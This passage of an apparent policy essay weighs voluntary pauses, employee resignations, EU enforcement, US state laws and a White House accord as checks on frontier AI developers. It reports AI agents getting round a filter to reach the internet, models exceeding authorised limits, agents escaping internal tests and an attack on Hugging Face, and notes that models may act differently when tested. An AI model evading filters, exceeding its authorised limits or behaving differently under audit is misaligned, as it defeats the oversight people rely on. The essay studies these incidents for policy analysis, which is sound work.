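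OpenAI had to stop again within a month. On 20 September an agent in training got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use external tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

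These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging, because the company acted on a test result before the public could use the model. The training pauses came only after agents had done something their developers did not want, and if that first failure had been irreversible, pausing would have been too late to prevent the harm.

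The companies also set the terms of their own pauses. At Fort Detrick, the CDC decided which work had to stop and what the laboratory had to fix before restarting. OpenAI made both decisions itself, and the safeguards it had added by the end of August did not prevent the incident in September. Its managers may have been sincerely worried about safety, but they also had to consider lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers who might not want software that attacks other companies. A few weeks' delay could do the company less harm than these. The pauses therefore do not show what either company would do if stopping meant permanently losing its position to a rival.

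### Resignations and a letter from employees

Leo XIV's appeal to developers in *Magnifica Humanitas* assumes that individual engineers can make a difference, and several had already tried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed such agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested.

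Like Rotblat, these people left colleagues who carried on with the work. Resignations can also make a company's staff less cautious on average. If one employee in ten is worried enough to object and half of those leave, only about 5% of the remaining staff are that worried.

An employee who stays can warn someone, if the law and the company allow it. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried them was legal. California has since given some protection to employees of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Because the company enforces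 these promises itself, they depend on its managers, whereas a right to sue would not.

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and allowed whistleblowers to go to court. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

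In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking government for an international effort to manage the speed of AI development. Like employees who resign, they acted on conscience, but they wanted an institution that could restrain their own employers and everyone else's at the same time, which they could not achieve by being more careful in their own work. Hardin's herdsmen would be in the same position if they voted for a limit that none of them would keep alone.

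Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of what each person would give up. Employees could still have considerable power if they acted together. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They used that power to restore a leader, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the outcome. No one knows whether a similar number would threaten to leave over a safety measure that reduced the value of those shares.

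### European powers and American laws

The European Commission has the strongest binding powers so far. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the 3% limit would be €1.2 billion. A firm that expected to earn several billion from an early release might accept that fine even if it were certain to be caught, but losing access to the European market would be harder to accept.

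The Commission has used its powers cautiously. It asked companies for information in October and sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that developers had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A duty to report therefore misses incidents that companies have not noticed.

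Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, it had only sent questions and was assessing the answers. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, because the Act has exemptions for research and the agents escaped during internal tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree on this question. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If it loses that argument, its strongest powers may begin only when a model goes on sale, which would be too late for a disaster that started in a laboratory.

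The Commission is also short of staff. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much computing power a company has used.

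In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026, although senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

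That trade could leave the public better or worse protected. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a similar dispute in the House over the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new audit, risk disclosure and incident reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors later proposed letting stricter state laws stand. A federal minimum would add protection in states without rules, while a federal maximum could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

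The November 2026 midterm elections improved the prospects for federal AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 seats in the House. President Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives would have to join them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that some members of both parties support compulsory rules for frontier developers, so such a majority is possible but far from assured.

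### The White House accord and its auditors

Trump prefers what he calls self-policing. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*).

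The signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders could easily see if the signatories missed these dates, a check the 2023 commitments did not offer.

The Gujarat trial found that auditors' honesty depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked them. The table shows who does each of these in three of the current schemes.

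| | Who chooses the outside expert | Who pays | Who checks the expert's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | The company | The company | A committee of the company's board |
| **Anthropic's risk reports** | Anthropic, with approval from its trust | Presumably Anthropic | Nobody formally, but reviewers publish their findings |
| **Outside testing under the EU's AI Act** | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | The Commission, which can also test models itself |

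The accord is most like the old system there, under which plants hired their own auditors. A board committee offers some protection, but its members owe their duties to the same company.

Anthropic has thought harder about conflicts of interest. Its reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not depend on AI developers for all their income. They may publish criticisms but not trade secrets. According to Anthropic (2026), since April the choice of reviewers has needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can also request a review itself. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

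The policy requires an outside review only when a risk report covers a model above a certain level of ability and leaves out important information. Anthropic judges whether a model has reached that level, and said in February that none had. The trust can now ask for a review, which reduces this problem if it is willing to do so. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, so the company could pass even if those procedures were too weak.

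Illinois will have an advantage over both arrangements because a developer cannot cancel a legal duty by revising its policy. But the audits that were falsified in Gujarat were also required by law. If developers in Illinois hire and pay their own auditors, the state may need reforms like those tested in Gujarat, including rechecks of the auditors' work.

Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than repeating a smoke measurement. Few people outside the companies have the necessary skills, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. That strengthens her case for outside scrutiny but also makes a clean audit weaker evidence of safety.

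### The case against binding rules now

The most basic objection is that nobody knows enough to write good rules. The risks are uncertain, the tests are ambiguous, and the companies understand the technology better than any regulator. In Shavell's model, regulation has the least advantage under these conditions. A strict rule based on a mistaken fear could delay useful medicines or software that finds security flaws.

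Supporters of regulation can reply that a government need not specify the safeguards. It can require developers to report incidents, admit inspectors and make a convincing case that a model is safe before they train or release it. These duties would also produce information that regulators now lack. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such a case and whether it is good enough. However, someone must still decide what counts as convincing, and a regulator with 36 experts may rely on the company's analysis.

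Rules can also become outdated quickly or fail from the start to cover the harm they were meant to address. The attack on Hugging Face prompted two members of the House to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its system, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

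The EU has had trouble with timing too. It postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a specialist body update the details, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of listed chemicals. An updated list would still fail if it covered only released models and the danger came from unreleased ones, so choosing what to regulate matters more than revising the rules quickly.

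A third objection is that regulation protects large companies from new competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable because some of the companies calling for regulation could afford a large compliance department. Ferguson still opened an investigation into several of them under existing law.

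Exempting small developers addresses most of this concern. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the developer sells them, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A start-up would fall well below both figures. But the cost of building a given capability tends to fall, so a threshold that exempts small firms today could later exempt a dangerous one. A government would have to lower the threshold as training became cheaper, and small firms would then have good reason to object.

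Opponents of regulation also argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose a military and economic lead without making anyone safer. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and that his vice president has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Anthropic makes a similar argument about competing companies.

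Each government has reason to race, whatever the other does, if the main risk is that AI gives one country a decisive advantage over another. If the main risk is instead that nobody can control the most powerful systems, building one first brings no lasting advantage, and both governments would gain from stopping as long as each could verify that the other had stopped. Officials who are unsure which risk is greater will probably prepare to race, because they know how to win a race.

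Rules can also affect companies and governments abroad. A foreign company that wants to sell in Europe must obey European law there, and governments could use access to their markets to bring others into an agreement, as they did with the ozone treaty. That would have little effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other, but it does not limit what either may build. The EU is seeking a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

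### Why the record cannot yet rank the remedies

The binding rules are too new for a fair test. By December 2026, the Commission had held its full powers over general-purpose models for four months and had fined nobody under them. New York's law had not taken effect, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away. Companies have had three years to break their voluntary commitments, so comparing those broken promises with laws that officials have barely used would unfairly favor the laws.

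The two remedies also overlap in time. OpenAI and Anthropic cut back their work in August, just as the Commission gained its powers and while both companies faced public criticism. Their managers may have acted from conscience, fear of regulators or the need to repair a technical fault, and probably from some mixture of these. Even an honest manager might not know which motive was decisive.

Counting reported incidents will not settle whether a law has reduced harm either, because the law can change how many incidents the public hears about. Suppose developers have eight serious incidents in a year and disclose half of them. The next year, a reporting law cuts the true number to six, and companies disclose all six. The public count would rise from four to six, so the law would appear to have made things worse even though it prevented a quarter of the incidents. A company that looks hard for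 failures and discloses them will likewise appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

Researchers may never have a comparison group for the new rules, because every leading developer wants customers in Europe, New York and Illinois, and so the same few companies will face most of the rules at about the same time. Researchers could compare them with developers that avoid those markets, but a company that gives up so many customers to avoid an audit probably differs in other ways too.
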